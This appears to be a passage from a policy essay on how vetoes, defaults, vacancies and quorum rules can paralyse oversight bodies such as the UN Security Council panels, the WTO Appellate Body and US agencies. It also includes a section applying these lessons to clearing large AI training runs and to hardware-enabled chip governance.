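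### The Iran snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran also set a low threshold for penalties. Iran would limit its nuclear programme, and the Security Council would lift the sanctions it had imposed since 2006. The difficulty was that if Iran cheated, new sanctions would need a new resolution, which Russia or China could veto.

Resolution 2231 solved this with what Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, calls a "trigger termination", a clause that lets someone other than the Council end all or part of a resolution. She divides such clauses into three components:

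- the activator, here any single state taking part in the deal, including, in theory, Iran;
- the standard, here that state's belief that another was failing significantly to keep its commitments;
- the time before the clause takes effect, here 30 days.

The deal also required a complaint to go through its own dispute procedure first, so the whole process took at least 65 days. Within the final 30 days, the Council had to vote on a draft that would *continue* the sanctions relief. If the draft failed, the old sanctions returned. Russia could not use its veto to save the relief, because a veto could only block the draft, but the United States, Britain or France could each end the relief by vetoing it.

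Galbraith contrasts the clause with what the legal scholar David Caron called the "reverse veto". Once the Council has adopted a resolution with no end date, any permanent member can keep it in force by vetoing its repeal, as the United States did with the sanctions on Iraq after the first Gulf war. A government that foresees this will hesitate to let a resolution pass. A trigger makes agreement easier because a doubtful member knows it can get out later.

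She also noted that a clause one state can activate based only on its own belief gives weak protection against arbitrary use, and she thought it lawful "with little room to spare". For most future resolutions she recommended a higher threshold. Possible activators include two permanent members acting together, a majority of the Council or the Secretary-General. Drafters should also define carefully who can activate the clause. In 2020 the United States, which had left the deal two years earlier, tried to trigger the snapback, and most of the Council replied that it was no longer a participant.

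France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback clause on Iran sanctions in late August 2025, less than two months before it was due to expire. The Council voted on 19 September. Four members voted to continue sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft needed nine votes in favour, so nobody had to use a veto. A week later, a proposal to extend the relief for six months failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September.

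Russia's deputy ambassador had already denied in the Council that any snapback had taken place or ever would, as RFE/RL (2025), the US-funded broadcaster, reported. Moscow argued that the three Europeans had broken the deal themselves and had no right to invoke it. China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal. Iran maintains that the resolution lapsed on 18 October 2025, according to Iran International's *Iran says UN Resolution 2231 has formally ended* (2025). Britain replied that a participant's notification was all the text required. On the wording Britain has the better case, but Russia and China have been able to act on their view ever since, because other parts of the sanctions regime have ordinary defaults:

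| Part of the regime | What happens without a decision | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The sanctions | They return after 30 days | Back in force, though Russia and Iran deny it |
| The committee that supervises them | It continues, with no end date | Russia and China say the Council cannot revive it |
| Members of the expert panel | The seats stay empty | António Guterres proposed names, which never won approval |
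| The panel's mandate | It ends after a year | Russia and China vetoed its renewal |

Russia and China vetoed the panel's renewal on 17 September 2026, although eleven of the fifteen members voted for it, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Russia's ambassador said the renewal had no legal basis because the snapback itself was illegal. Security Council Report (2025), an independent organisation that follows the Council, had noted warnings that Russia and China might contest both the committee and the panel. Shortly before the sanctions returned, an Iran analyst at the FDD told RFE/RL that he would judge the snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the panel.

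A legal obligation can take effect again without anyone acting, but a monitoring panel needs members, and somebody has to approve them. The snapback restored the sanctions automatically but left the appointment of monitors to the normal procedure, so the sanctions are in force with no UN experts to report who is breaking them.

### Sunset clauses and the end of the North Korea panel

A sunset clause let Russia end the UN Security Council's expert monitoring of sanctions on North Korea with a single veto. A panel of experts investigated breaches of the sanctions on the country's nuclear programme, and its mandate expired each year unless the Council renewed it. Russia vetoed the renewal in March 2024 and the panel's work ended, although a group of governments later took it up outside the UN. The sanctions had no end date and stayed in force, and Russia could not have repealed them if the United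 States, Britain or France had objected.

In September 2026 the deputy American ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, accused Russia and China of trying to "stifle reporting that implicates their own activities", and said that the appointment of experts for Yemen and the Central African Republic had also met delays or refusals. The United States is a party to the dispute, but by 2024 the North Korea panel had been examining reports of arms shipments to Russia, so Russia, the blocking member, had a direct interest in stopping its reports.

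Sunset clauses are still useful because they keep members from being stuck with a body or a penalty that no longer makes sense, and they encourage officials who want another term to listen to complaints. Russia's request for regular renewal of the North Korea sanctions also had some merit, since penalties that a single permanent member can prolong indefinitely are hard to defend. However, Galbraith finds sunset clauses more rigid than triggers because they take effect on a fixed date whatever has happened in the meantime.

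It is better to put end dates on the burdens an oversight body imposes than on its power to monitor and report, which should continue until a majority votes to end it. The Security Council did the reverse with North Korea, where the sanctions have no end date but the mandate of the panel monitoring them had to be renewed regularly. If the founders insist on a periodic review of the whole body, they can keep a single veto from ending it by letting a majority renew the mandate, or by extending the mandate for another year when the vote fails. Either rule makes it harder to close a body that has become useless, but that seems tolerable because members can still cut its budget.

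### "No opinion" in Brussels

A charter can also let someone else decide when a body deadlocks. The European Union does this with genetically modified crops. When a company applies to sell one, the European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts an authorisation. A committee of officials from the member states votes on it under the double majority of states and population. Often neither supporters nor opponents reach that majority, and the result is recorded as "no opinion". The draft then goes to an Appeal Committee. If that committee also gives no opinion, the Commission may adopt the authorisation itself.

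On 4 June 2026, an EU committee gave no opinion on two GM soybeans or on renewing the authorisation of a maize, and the drafts went to appeal. On 2 June, the Appeal Committee had reached no opinion on other crops, and the Commission said it would proceed, according to the European Union's *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026).

A few hostile governments therefore cannot keep a crop off the market unless they win a large enough majority in the Appeal Committee. The drawback is that a minister who fears voters at home can abstain, knowing that the Commission will approve the crop and take the blame. Jean-Claude Juncker, then Commission President, complained of this in 2016, when governments could not agree on a weedkiller.

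### What silence should mean for an AI developer

An oversight body may fail to answer a developer that needs clearance to train a very large model. American drug law treats an agency's silence differently for small and large steps. A company may start a clinical trial, a small and closely watched step, 30 days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. But the company may not sell the drug until the agency approves it, however long that takes.

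The choice depends on the cost of the two possible mistakes. Let q be the chance that an unreviewed training run is dangerous, L the loss if it goes ahead and is, and D the cost of holding up a safe one. Prohibition is cheaper on average when qL > (1 − q)D, which is the same as

q > D / (D + L)

If the loss from a dangerous model would be a thousand times the harm from delay, the model should stay prohibited when the body cannot decide, as long as the chance of danger exceeds about one in a thousand. People who expect advanced AI to be an ordinary technology estimate a far smaller loss and conclude that the model should be allowed. The calculation also treats the harm from delay as fixed, although it grows with every month of waiting. If one member can hold up the clearance indefinitely, all the model's benefits are lost, including any contribution to safety research.

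The fullest treatment of this question is *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA. It discusses AI chips with a built-in processor that would enforce an agreed set of rules. In the basic design, every member of a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must sign each update to the rules. Each update expires after a set period, such as three months, and a chip whose rules had expired would lock down unless the design provided otherwise.

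A failure to sign would then stop AI work everywhere, and any approver could demand concessions for its signature. Aarne and Petrie point to a worse possibility, in which an approver that had secretly found a way round the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign and disable everyone else's chips. They therefore let a majority of approvers extend the existing rules when the group cannot agree on new ones. But with only three approvers, two could join forces against the third. If a single signature were enough for an extension instead, an approver could agree to stricter rules in public and quietly prolong the old ones in some of its own data centres.

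They also consider keeping the veto, so that AI development would go ahead only with the consent of all the major stakeholders. This might be justified for a technology whose consequences could be global and possibly existential. To limit the damage from a refusal, they suggest separating the chips used for research from those that run existing systems. The chips running existing systems could fall back on a "baseline ruleset" that allows ordinary use but not the development of new models. A hospital's software, for example, would keep working while governments argued about the next training run. They expect this to be very hard to build into the early versions of the hardware.

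The case for a veto in AI oversight is strongest when the default is that nobody trains a dangerous model. Blocking then preserves something most people want, whereas critics of vetoes assume it preserves something bad. In that case, an overcautious member only delays the others.

One objection is that the same veto protects lax rules. All the approvers must agree to tighten a rule, so Aarne and Petrie conclude that the most risk-tolerant approver would set the level of caution. A veto makes the system safer only if the current rules are already strict or stricter ones take effect when they expire. Letting a majority extend the old rules keeps the chips running, but it removes much of the pressure to agree on better rules.

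A member may also use its veto for reasons unrelated to safety. Russia held up meetings on mines in a dispute over the European Union's speaking time, and a government could likewise withhold clearance for an AI model to win a tariff dispute. Prohibition also binds only those who obey it, so a state with a hidden data centre gains from every month its rivals wait. Aarne and Petrie themselves think major states would refuse to be shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

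Neither permission by silence nor prohibition by silence is safe when the parties who benefit from the default can also cause the delay. In the invented agency described earlier, Estmark wanted to shield a company on its own territory. If silence meant permission, Estmark would only have to keep the council from deciding until the deadline passed. If silence meant prohibition, Norvia could use the same delay to cripple a competitor.

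A time limit helps only if something sensible happens when it runs out. In EU merger control, the Commission's silence at the deadline counts as clearance. This forces the Commission to work quickly, although it can stop the clock when a company fails to supply information. Under the same rule, an understaffed AI regulator would have to choose between refusing applications it had not read and letting them through.

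The EU's treatment of GM crops suggests a better model for the largest training runs. The run would stay on hold while the council deliberated. At the deadline, the decision would pass to a named official or a small expert panel, which would have to approve or reject the run and give reasons. The council could overturn that decision by a majority. Neither Estmark nor Norvia would then gain much by stalling the council. The drawback is that a few unelected people would hold a great deal of power, and both governments would have every reason to keep the post vacant at the deadline.

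## Appointments: how the WTO lost its appeal court

A government can stop an oversight body by keeping its posts empty, and it never has to argue about a particular case. Between 2017 and 2020 the United States closed the World Trade Organization's appeal court this way, without amending a treaty or winning a vote. The members needed a consensus to replace judges as their terms ran out, and the United States declined to join it.

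### One step without a default

The Appellate Body heard appeals on points of law from the panels that first judge a trade dispute. Its seven members served four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them heard each appeal. Van den Bossche (2021), in *The Demise of the WTO Appellate Body*, counts 148 adopted reports by October 2021, compared with 77 judgments from the International Court of Justice (ICJ) since 1995. As a former chair of the Appellate Body, he is hardly neutral about its end, but he gives a full account of the rules that failed.

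The Dispute Settlement Body uses negative consensus to set up panels, adopt reports and authorise retaliation. Every other decision, including the appointment of appeal judges, needs ordinary consensus, with no option to vote. A committee of five ambassadors and the Director-General interviewed the candidates and proposed a name. Before 2017 the only member to object to the committee's choice was Taiwan, which at first opposed a Chinese candidate in 2008. The treaty requires vacancies to be "filled as they arise", but it sets no deadline and names nobody to fill them if the members do not.

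### From one refusal to an empty bench

The United States had used appointments to show displeasure before. According to a report for the US Congress, *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* (Hart and Murrill, 2021), it declined to support a second term for its own national, Jennifer Hillman, in 2011 and opposed Kenya's candidate, James Gathii, in 2014. In May 2016 it refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean law professor, mainly because of four rulings he had taken part in. All thirteen living former members of the Appellate Body protested that there must be "no opening whatsoever to the prospect of political interference" (Kanth, 2016, *Former AB Members censure US on Chang reappointment veto*).

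Members gave Chang's seat to another South Korean, and the bench was full at the end of 2016. But any judge hoping for a second term now had reason to worry about offending a government that could block it.

In 2017 the Trump administration went from refusing particular judges to refusing all of them.

| Date | What happened | Judges left |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2017 | Ricardo Ramírez-Hernández's second term ends | 6 |
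| August 2017 | Hyun Chong Kim, Chang's successor, resigns to become South Korea's trade minister | 5 |
| 11 December 2017 | Peter Van den Bossche's second term ends | 4 |
| 30 September 2018 | Shree Baboo Chekitan Servansing's first term ends, and the United States refuses him a second | 3 |
| 10 December 2019 | The second terms of Thomas Graham and Ujal Singh Bhatia end | 1 |
| 30 November 2020 | Hong Zhao's term ends | 0 |

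From 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body could not form a bench of three. Washington had let the seat of its own national, Graham, lapse along with the rest. The US Trade Representative, Robert Lighthizer, had told a Senate committee in March 2019 that the crisis gave him "leverage" for broader reform of the WTO. A veto over one ruling would have given him much less leverage, because most members cared more about having a court than about any single ruling.

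Other members tried to meet the American objections. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, led talks that produced a draft decision restating the limits on the judges. They would decide appeals within 90 days unless the parties agreed otherwise, leave panels' findings of fact alone, and not treat earlier rulings as binding precedent. The selection of a new judge would start automatically 180 days before a term ended. The United States rejected the draft in October 2019. Its ambassador, Dennis Shea, doubted that judges who had ignored the old rules would obey new ones. Even if the United States had accepted the draft, appointing a judge would still have required consensus, so any member could have blocked the next one.

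### The American complaints and the answers

Washington's objections to the Appellate Body go back to the presidency of George W. Bush. One is that appeals take longer than the 90 days the treaty allows. Until 2011 the judges mostly met the limit or asked the parties to accept a delay. Then they stopped asking, and by 2021 the average length of an appeal since the court began was 141 days. The United States protested in 2011 in a dispute over Chinese tyres that it had just won, which suggests that it objected on principle. It later argued that a late report is no longer adopted automatically and needs ordinary consensus.

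Van den Bossche replies that no other international court works to a limit like the three months allowed for appeals, that appeals had grown far larger, and that the United States itself opposed hiring more staff for the judges. The American reading of the deadline is the natural one, but the consequence Washington drew from it would have let the losing side veto every case too complicated to finish in time.

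Judges also kept working after their terms ended. Rule 15 of the court's working procedures let a departing judge finish an appeal already under way if the court authorised it. Ramírez-Hernández and Van den Bossche both took part in a May 2018 ruling on European subsidies to Airbus, Ramírez-Hernández more than ten months after his term had ended. The ruling favoured the United States, which still objected, arguing that only the member governments can appoint a judge. The defence of Rule 15 is that without it, a new bench might have to start the case again. Judges at the ICJ and the International Criminal Court (ICC) also finish their cases, but the founding treaties of those courts expressly allow it, as Hart and Murrill point out, whereas the WTO's judges wrote Rule 15 themselves.

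The most serious charge is that the judges made law. The treaty forbids rulings that add to members' obligations or reduce their rights. The United States says the court issued such rulings repeatedly in cases about subsidies, dumping and emergency tariffs, and in October 2026 it listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. The best known concerns "zeroing", a way of calculating anti-dumping duties that ignores export sales above the home price instead of letting them offset those below it. The judges repeatedly ruled against zeroing, although American officials insist that their country never agreed to give it up. In 2020 the US Trade Representative's office objected on constitutional grounds, saying that Americans should not have to submit to "a rule imposed by three individuals sitting in Geneva".

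Most other members reject the charge. Van den Bossche argues that negotiators deliberately left many passages of the agreements vague, so somebody has to settle what they mean, and that the United States has shown only that it dislikes the results. He concedes that the judges were wrong to review panels' findings about the meaning of a country's own law. Hart and Murrill suggest that the trouble there may have been inconsistency and error more than a wish for power. Howse, a law professor in New York who opposes both nostalgia for the old court and panic over its loss, makes a harder criticism in his 2023 essay *Unappealable but not Unappealing*. He writes that the judges ignored a provision telling them to defer to national authorities in dumping cases, which supports the Americans on the rulings they resent most.

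The United States also had a point that the appeal court's rulings were hard to correct. When a national court misreads a statute, the legislature can rewrite it. WTO members can adopt a binding interpretation by a three-quarters majority, but they have never done so, and they decide nearly everything else by consensus. A government convinced that the judges had invented a rule therefore had no realistic way to get it changed, but it could always veto new judges. Drafters could reduce the temptation to use such a veto by, for example, letting a majority of members overrule an interpretation for future cases, though this would help only if members were willing to vote.

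### Appeals into the void

Under the WTO's rules, a panel's report cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, and the Appellate Body has no judges to decide appeals. A government that loses before a panel can therefore block the report by appealing "into the void", as trade lawyers call it. The winner then cannot get members to supervise compliance or authorise retaliation. Losing governments have regained the veto they had under GATT, and any of the 166 members can use it, including those that want the Appellate Body restored.

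When the appeal court fell below three judges in December 2019, thirteen appeals were waiting. The judges finished three of them, leaving ten. By 1 October 2021 the number of stuck cases had reached 21, and in those 22 months members had adopted only one panel report. Saudi Arabia filed an appeal in July 2020 even though the court could no longer hear new cases, and the United States did the same that October in a dispute over its tariffs on Chinese goods.

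On 24 February 2026 the United States again appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case. It was appealing a panel ruling that upheld China's complaint about tax credits under the Inflation Reduction Act, the American climate and energy law of 2022. At the same meeting the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal to appoint Appellate Body members, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026). Three months earlier the European Union, which has campaigned for a working appeal system, had also appealed to the empty body after a panel found fault with its duties on Indonesian steel. The EU had asked Indonesia several times to settle the appeal by arbitration. Indonesia appealed too.

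The possibility of such an appeal also affects cases in which nobody has filed one. In April 2026 members let the parties to an older dispute postpone the adoption of a panel report. According to USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), members could still adopt the report later by negative consensus, unless either side appealed first. China and Türkiye have likewise asked members to wait until 17 December before considering a July 2026 report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles. The parties may well negotiate a sensible settlement in the meantime, but the losing side knows that it can block the ruling by appealing.

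Howse thinks the alarm is overdone. He observed that governments kept bringing cases and panels kept following the Appellate Body's old rulings, which probably disappointed those in Washington who had hoped to be rid of them. He also recalls that the European Union ignored adverse rulings on hormones and bananas for years while the court still had judges. The case numbers only partly support him. Members had filed 606 disputes by October 2021, and Brazil's complaint against the American duties, filed in 2026, is number 646. That is about 40 new disputes in five years, compared with 39 in 2018 alone.

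On 24 November 2026 the United States blocked Colombia's proposal to fill the court's vacancies, the 102nd such block. The proposal had the support of 132 members, about 80 per cent of the membership, and more than 25 spoke for it. In May the United States had complained that repeating an item that "does not itself propose any reform" achieves nothing (Kanth, 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*). In November it added that the court should not operate in full while members were still discussing its reform. Colombia replied that the duty to fill vacancies applies regardless of those talks. The treaty's wording favours Colombia, but nobody can enforce it. According to the WTO, members have also begun to discuss making panel reports final, which would end appeals into the void by giving up the right of appeal.

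### The veto over the choice of UN Secretary-General

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation. A candidate needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The Charter sets no deadline and has no procedure for resolving a deadlock.

In 1950 the Soviet Union vetoed a new term for the first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie of Norway. The General Assembly extended his term by three years on its own authority, and the Soviet Union then refused to deal with him. He announced his resignation in 1952. In 1981 China blocked Kurt Waldheim of Austria and the United States blocked Salim Ahmed Salim of Tanzania in repeated ballots, until both stood aside and the Security Council chose Javier Pérez de Cuéllar of Peru. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali of Egypt, although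 the other fourteen Council members voted for him.

Lie's last years in office are the best argument for the veto over who becomes Secretary-General. A Secretary-General has few powers beyond persuasion and can do little to mediate with a state that will not speak to him. The argument is much weaker for judges and inspectors, who need to be competent and impartial but do not need every government's goodwill.

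The Council held its first straw poll on Guterres's successor on 30 July 2026, as Massoud (2026), in *UN Security Council holds first secret straw poll*, reported. In the ninth poll, on 20 November, at least two permanent members opposed each of the eight candidates, according to Arete News' *U.N. leadership race stalls; all eight candidates face potential vetoes* (2026). ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026) gives results for four of them in the tenth poll, on 30 November:

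| Candidate | Encourage | Discourage | Permanent members among the "discourage" votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebeca Grynspan, Costa Rica | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Lana Nusseibeh, United Arab Emirates | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Carolyn Rodrigues Birkett, Guyana | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Rafael Grossi, Argentina (head of the IAEA) | 7 | 8 | 3 |

Grynspan has two votes more than she needs, so without the veto she would probably become UN Secretary-General. The permanent members vote on red ballots, so a candidate can tell that one of them objects but not which one, whereas at the WTO everyone can see who is blocking an appointment.

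The UN has not said what will happen if the Council still has no candidate when Guterres leaves on 31 December, though some diplomats expect an under-secretary-general to act as caretaker. The delay also matters for AI because, as Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, the next Secretary-General inherits the UN's new scientific panel on AI and its dialogue among governments.

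### Holdover clauses

A holdover clause keeps members in office until someone replaces them. Under Article 13 of the ICJ's Statute, judges stay until their successors arrive, and they finish the cases they have begun even after being replaced. With the same rule, the Appellate Body would have lost only Kim, who resigned. It would have had six judges when the last term ended in 2020, and Van den Bossche, who joined in 2009, might still be hearing appeals.

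His seventeenth year on the bench would show the problem with the clause. A government that likes the sitting judges can keep them long past their four-year terms by refusing every successor. The judges also become less secure, because a majority that wants them gone can end their service at any time by agreeing on a replacement. The clause does not help when a judge dies or resigns.

Legislators sometimes cap the extension. A member of the US Federal Communications Commission, for example, may stay on after a term ends, but only until the end of the next session of Congress. The cap prevents indefinite service, but it also lets an obstructive Senate know how long it has to wait. Whatever the limit, drafters should put the extension clause in the charter, because a government can easily attack an extension that judges have granted to one another, as the quarrel over Rule 15 shows.

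### Staggered terms and single terms

The ICJ's fifteen judges serve nine-year terms, and five seats come up for election every three years, so one failed election cannot empty the court. The WTO's founders also staggered terms, by giving three of the first seven judges, chosen by lot, only two years. As a result, the Appellate Body took two and a half years to fall from seven judges to one, which gave governments time to negotiate. The last judge left in November 2020, the month Americans elected Joe Biden, but his administration continued to block appointments.

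Staggered terms delay a collapse, for a time that depends on the number of seats and the quorum, and they can make the first steps toward it look unimportant. When the bench fell from seven to six in 2017, appeals went on much as before. If all seven terms had ended on one day, the other WTO members would have faced the whole problem at once and might have been more willing to force a vote.

Longer terms give a member fewer chances to block appointments. Seven seats with four-year terms require an average of 7/4, or 1.75, decisions a year, counting reappointments. In 2018 China, the European Union, India and Montenegro proposed nine seats and a single term of six or eight years. Eight-year terms would require only 9/8, or about 1.1, decisions a year, even with two more judges. A single term also removes the threat of being refused reappointment, which the United States carried out against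 Chang. ICC judges already serve nine years with no re-election. The United States rejected the proposal because it would make judges less accountable. That is true, and members would have to keep a badly chosen judge for up to eight years.

### Repeated majority ballots

No permanent member of the Security Council can veto a judge of the ICJ. A candidate needs an absolute majority in both the General Assembly and the Security Council, where all fifteen votes count equally in these elections. If seats remain empty after three meetings, a joint conference of three members from each body can look for a compromise. If that fails, the judges already elected fill the seats, and the eldest has a casting vote in a tie.

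In November 2017 two candidates competed for the last open seat on the International Court of Justice. Dalveer Bhandari of India had a majority in the General Assembly, while Christopher Greenwood, the sitting British judge, had one in the Security Council. After repeated ballots Britain withdrew Greenwood, leaving the court without a British judge for the first time since it opened. In 2023 Russia's candidate also lost. Majority voting may exclude the same state repeatedly, and candidates need campaigns and traded votes to win, which don't test their legal ability. The General Assembly also filled the UN's AI panel by majority vote, over American objections.

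The 132 WTO members behind Colombia's proposal would easily win such a vote, but their legal right to hold one is less clear than advocates of voting suggest. Van den Bossche notes that the General Council handles disputes as the Dispute Settlement Body, which cannot vote. Members could refer the matter to the Ministerial Conference, which can vote, but he thinks ministers are very unlikely to outvote the United States on something so important.

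Other WTO members might be right to hesitate to appoint judges over United States objections, since the United States could respond by ignoring the new judges or leaving. Howse has suggested a new appeal tribunal whose jurisdiction the United States could accept case by case, as many states do with the ICJ. This would let a government avoid judges it distrusts without depriving other members of a court. That government would also lose less often, which may disadvantage its trading partners.

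### Whole slates

Members can also vote on all the candidates together. The European Parliament approves or rejects the entire European Commission in one vote, after hearings with each nominee. Under such a rule, a government that wants to block one person has to reject its own candidate too. In 2019, parliamentary committees turned down the French, Hungarian and Romanian nominees. Those countries nominated others, and the new Commission started a month late. The old one stayed in office in the meantime under a holdover rule.

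A slate deters a government that wants something from the body, but it probably would not have deterred Washington, which was prepared to lose its own judge. Slates also encourage governments to overlook one another's weak candidates. They are hard to combine with staggered terms, which prevent one refusal from emptying the whole body. Drafters who want both could renew a third of the seats at a time and vote on each third as a package.

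### Deadlines with an appointing authority

An appointing authority is a named person or office that fills a seat if the normal procedure has not done so by a deadline. The WTO's treaty already uses one for temporary posts. If the parties to a dispute cannot agree on an arbitrator to decide how much time the loser has to comply, the Director-General appoints one. According to the WTO, nearly all these arbitrators have been current or former members of the Appellate Body. But the Director-General could not appoint anyone to the Appellate Body itself.

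The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives the same power to the president of its tribunal in Hamburg. In 2013 the Philippines brought a case against China over the South China Sea, and China refused to name an arbitrator. The case went ahead because the tribunal's president, Shunji Yanai, appointed four of the five arbitrators, and in 2016 the panel ruled largely for the Philippines. China rejected the ruling, and its officials stressed that Yanai was Japanese. Whoever holds this power becomes a target for such attacks, and governments will fight harder over who gets the office.

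The rules also have to let an appointing authority fill seats itself, if necessary from a list of candidates that members have drawn up in advance. Guterres could only propose experts for the panel on Iran sanctions, and the seats are still empty.

The appointing authority's own post may also fall vacant. The WTO had no Director-General for six months from September 2020, because the United States alone opposed Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala until a new administration took office, and members could not agree on which deputy should act in the meantime. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the UN Secretary-General appoints the remaining members of a conciliation commission when the parties fail to, and that office could be empty in January. Under the law of the sea convention, if the tribunal's president cannot act or comes from one of the disputing states, the power to appoint passes to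 the next most senior judge who is available and comes from neither.

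## Quorum and the power to remove members

The WTO's Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals while it still had one judge, because each case needed three. A body's quorum determines how many seats a blocking member has to empty to stop its work.

### Members present and members in office

Members can defeat a quorum by walking out if it counts only those present at the meeting. If it instead counts everyone who holds a seat, whether or not they attend, only vacancies can defeat it. Many charters require a fixed number of members to attend, and both walkouts and vacancies can defeat that rule.

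If m members hold office and q must attend, it takes m − q + 1 absentees to stop a meeting. The IAEA Statute requires two thirds of the Board of Governors, or 24 of its 35 members, so twelve absentees can stop a meeting. When the Board told Iran in June 2026 to declare its uranium, thirteen members voted against or abstained. Their votes could not stop the resolution, but they could have stopped it by leaving together. Presumably most of the abstainers did not want to block it.

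In 2023, a boycott by some of its judges kept Poland's Constitutional Tribunal from ruling for months on a law the government needed to unlock EU recovery money. A full bench needed 11 of the 15 judges, and a group who believed the court president's term had ended refused to sit under her.

One member's absence can deny a body its quorum only when the number of members in office has fallen to the quorum. Two vacancies had left the fictional AI agency's expert panel in that position, so Estmark's expert could stop it from acting by not attending. Each vacancy therefore gives every remaining member more power to obstruct.

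A body without an attendance rule is much harder to paralyse by boycott. The UN Charter sets no quorum for the Security Council, only the number of votes needed for a decision. The Soviet delegate stayed away from January to August 1950 in protest at who held China's seat, and in June the Council recommended military help for South Korea without him.

### How long a block on appointments takes

Suppose a body has N seats with terms of T years, staggered evenly, so that a term ends every T/N years. If it needs q members in office, it can lose N − q of them and still act, and N − q + 1 empty seats stop it. A government now blocks every appointment and reappointment. The first seat falls vacant within T/N years, the next within 2T/N, and so on, so the body stops within

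(N − q + 1) · T/N years

If vacancies go unfilled and terms are evenly staggered, a body with nine seats, a quorum of five and six-year terms loses its quorum after 5 × 6/9, or 3.3 years. The same calculation gives 2.9 years for the WTO Appellate Body, which had seven seats, a quorum of three and four-year terms. It lasted that long after the Trump administration took office in January 2017.

The formula gives the longest time the body can keep its quorum. A block that begins just before a term ends will end the quorum sooner, after (N − q) · T/N years, which is 2.7 years in the nine-seat example. Deaths and resignations shorten the time further.

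Drafters can use the shorter figure to test whether a charter would withstand a hostile government that holds power for four years. With nine seats and a quorum of five, terms would have to exceed nine years for the body to be sure of outlasting that government. With a quorum of three, terms of just over six years would be enough. Neither arrangement would have saved the Appellate Body, because the next American administration continued to block appointments.

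### Dismissal instead of delay

This assumes that members serve out their terms. A government that can dismiss them at will does not have to wait for those terms to end, as the 2025 dismissals at four American bodies showed. The third column of the table applies the formula to each body, ignoring any holdover clause.

| Body | Seats, quorum, term | Time a block on appointments would need | What it could not do | For how long |
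|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) | 5, 3, 5 years | 3 years | Make final rulings on unfair labour practices and disputed union elections | Almost 11 months, to December 2025 |
| Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) | 3, 2, 7 years | 4.7 years | Make final rulings on federal employees' appeals against dismissal | About six months, to October 2025 |
| Federal Election Commission (FEC) | 6, 4, 6 years | 3 years | Investigate, fine, write rules, give formal advice or hold meetings | From May 2025, with a vote to restore it due on 7 December 2026 |
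| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) | 5, 3, 6 years | 3.6 years | Open or close investigations | From January 2025 to at least April 2026, apart from a brief court-ordered return |

The NLRB enforces labour law in private companies. On 27 January 2025 a White House official emailed one of its members, Gwynne Wilcox, to say she was fired. Her term ran to August 2028, and the statute allowed removal only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, after notice and a hearing. Her removal left the five-seat board with two members, one short of a quorum. Bureaucracy Times' *One Email Can Still Turn the National Labor Relations Board Off* (2026), a hostile blog post, compares removing one of the five members to abolishing the agency, but one removal was enough only because two seats were already empty. On a full board the president would have had to fire three people.

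Regional offices kept investigating complaints and running elections, according to Mondaq, and administrative judges kept hearing cases. Nobody could review the judges' decisions, so a company that lost could appeal and wait. The Senate restored the quorum on 18 December 2025 by confirming two of the president's nominees, according to Bloomberg Government's *NLRB Regains Quorum as Senate Confirms Trump Labor Slate* (2025). In August 2026 it confirmed another Republican and a second term for the Democrat David Prouty. That gave Republicans enough votes to undo decisions that had helped unions, according to Wiessner's *US Senate confirms Trump nominees for labor board, cementing Republican control* (2026). The president had thus chosen when the board lost its quorum and who would be on it when the quorum was restored.

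The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) hears appeals from civil servants who say the government dismissed them unlawfully. Trump fired one of its members, Cathy Harris, in February 2025, while his administration was dismissing thousands of federal employees. Lower courts reinstated her, but that spring the Supreme Court let the removal stand while the case continued. Because a retirement had already reduced the board to two, this left it with one member. In March 2026 the reconstituted board upheld the Justice Department's firing of two immigration judges, according to Federal News Network's *Fired DOJ immigration judges granted rare full-court appellate hearing* (2026). A full federal appeals court has agreed to review that decision.

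Unfilled vacancies, like dismissals, can leave a body without a quorum for years. The MSPB had no quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 because two presidents and the Senate failed to fill its seats, and nearly 3,800 cases were waiting when it regained one.

Dismissal was one of several reasons the FEC, which polices money in federal elections, lost its quorum. One Republican commissioner resigned in January 2025, Trump fired the Democrat Ellen Weintraub, and the Republican Allen Dickerson left when his term expired on 30 April, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most FEC work on pause without a quorum*. Dickerson chose to leave although a holdover clause would have let him stay until a successor arrived. Trump then named no candidates for more than nine months, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026). Another resignation left two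 commissioners, both Democrats.

By December 2026 more than 300 enforcement cases were waiting. About a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026), so the delay may let the accused in those cases escape penalties. In March 2026 FEC lawyers told a federal judge that the commission could not oppose a lawsuit over its handling of a complaint, because doing so takes four votes and it had only two commissioners (FEC, 2026).

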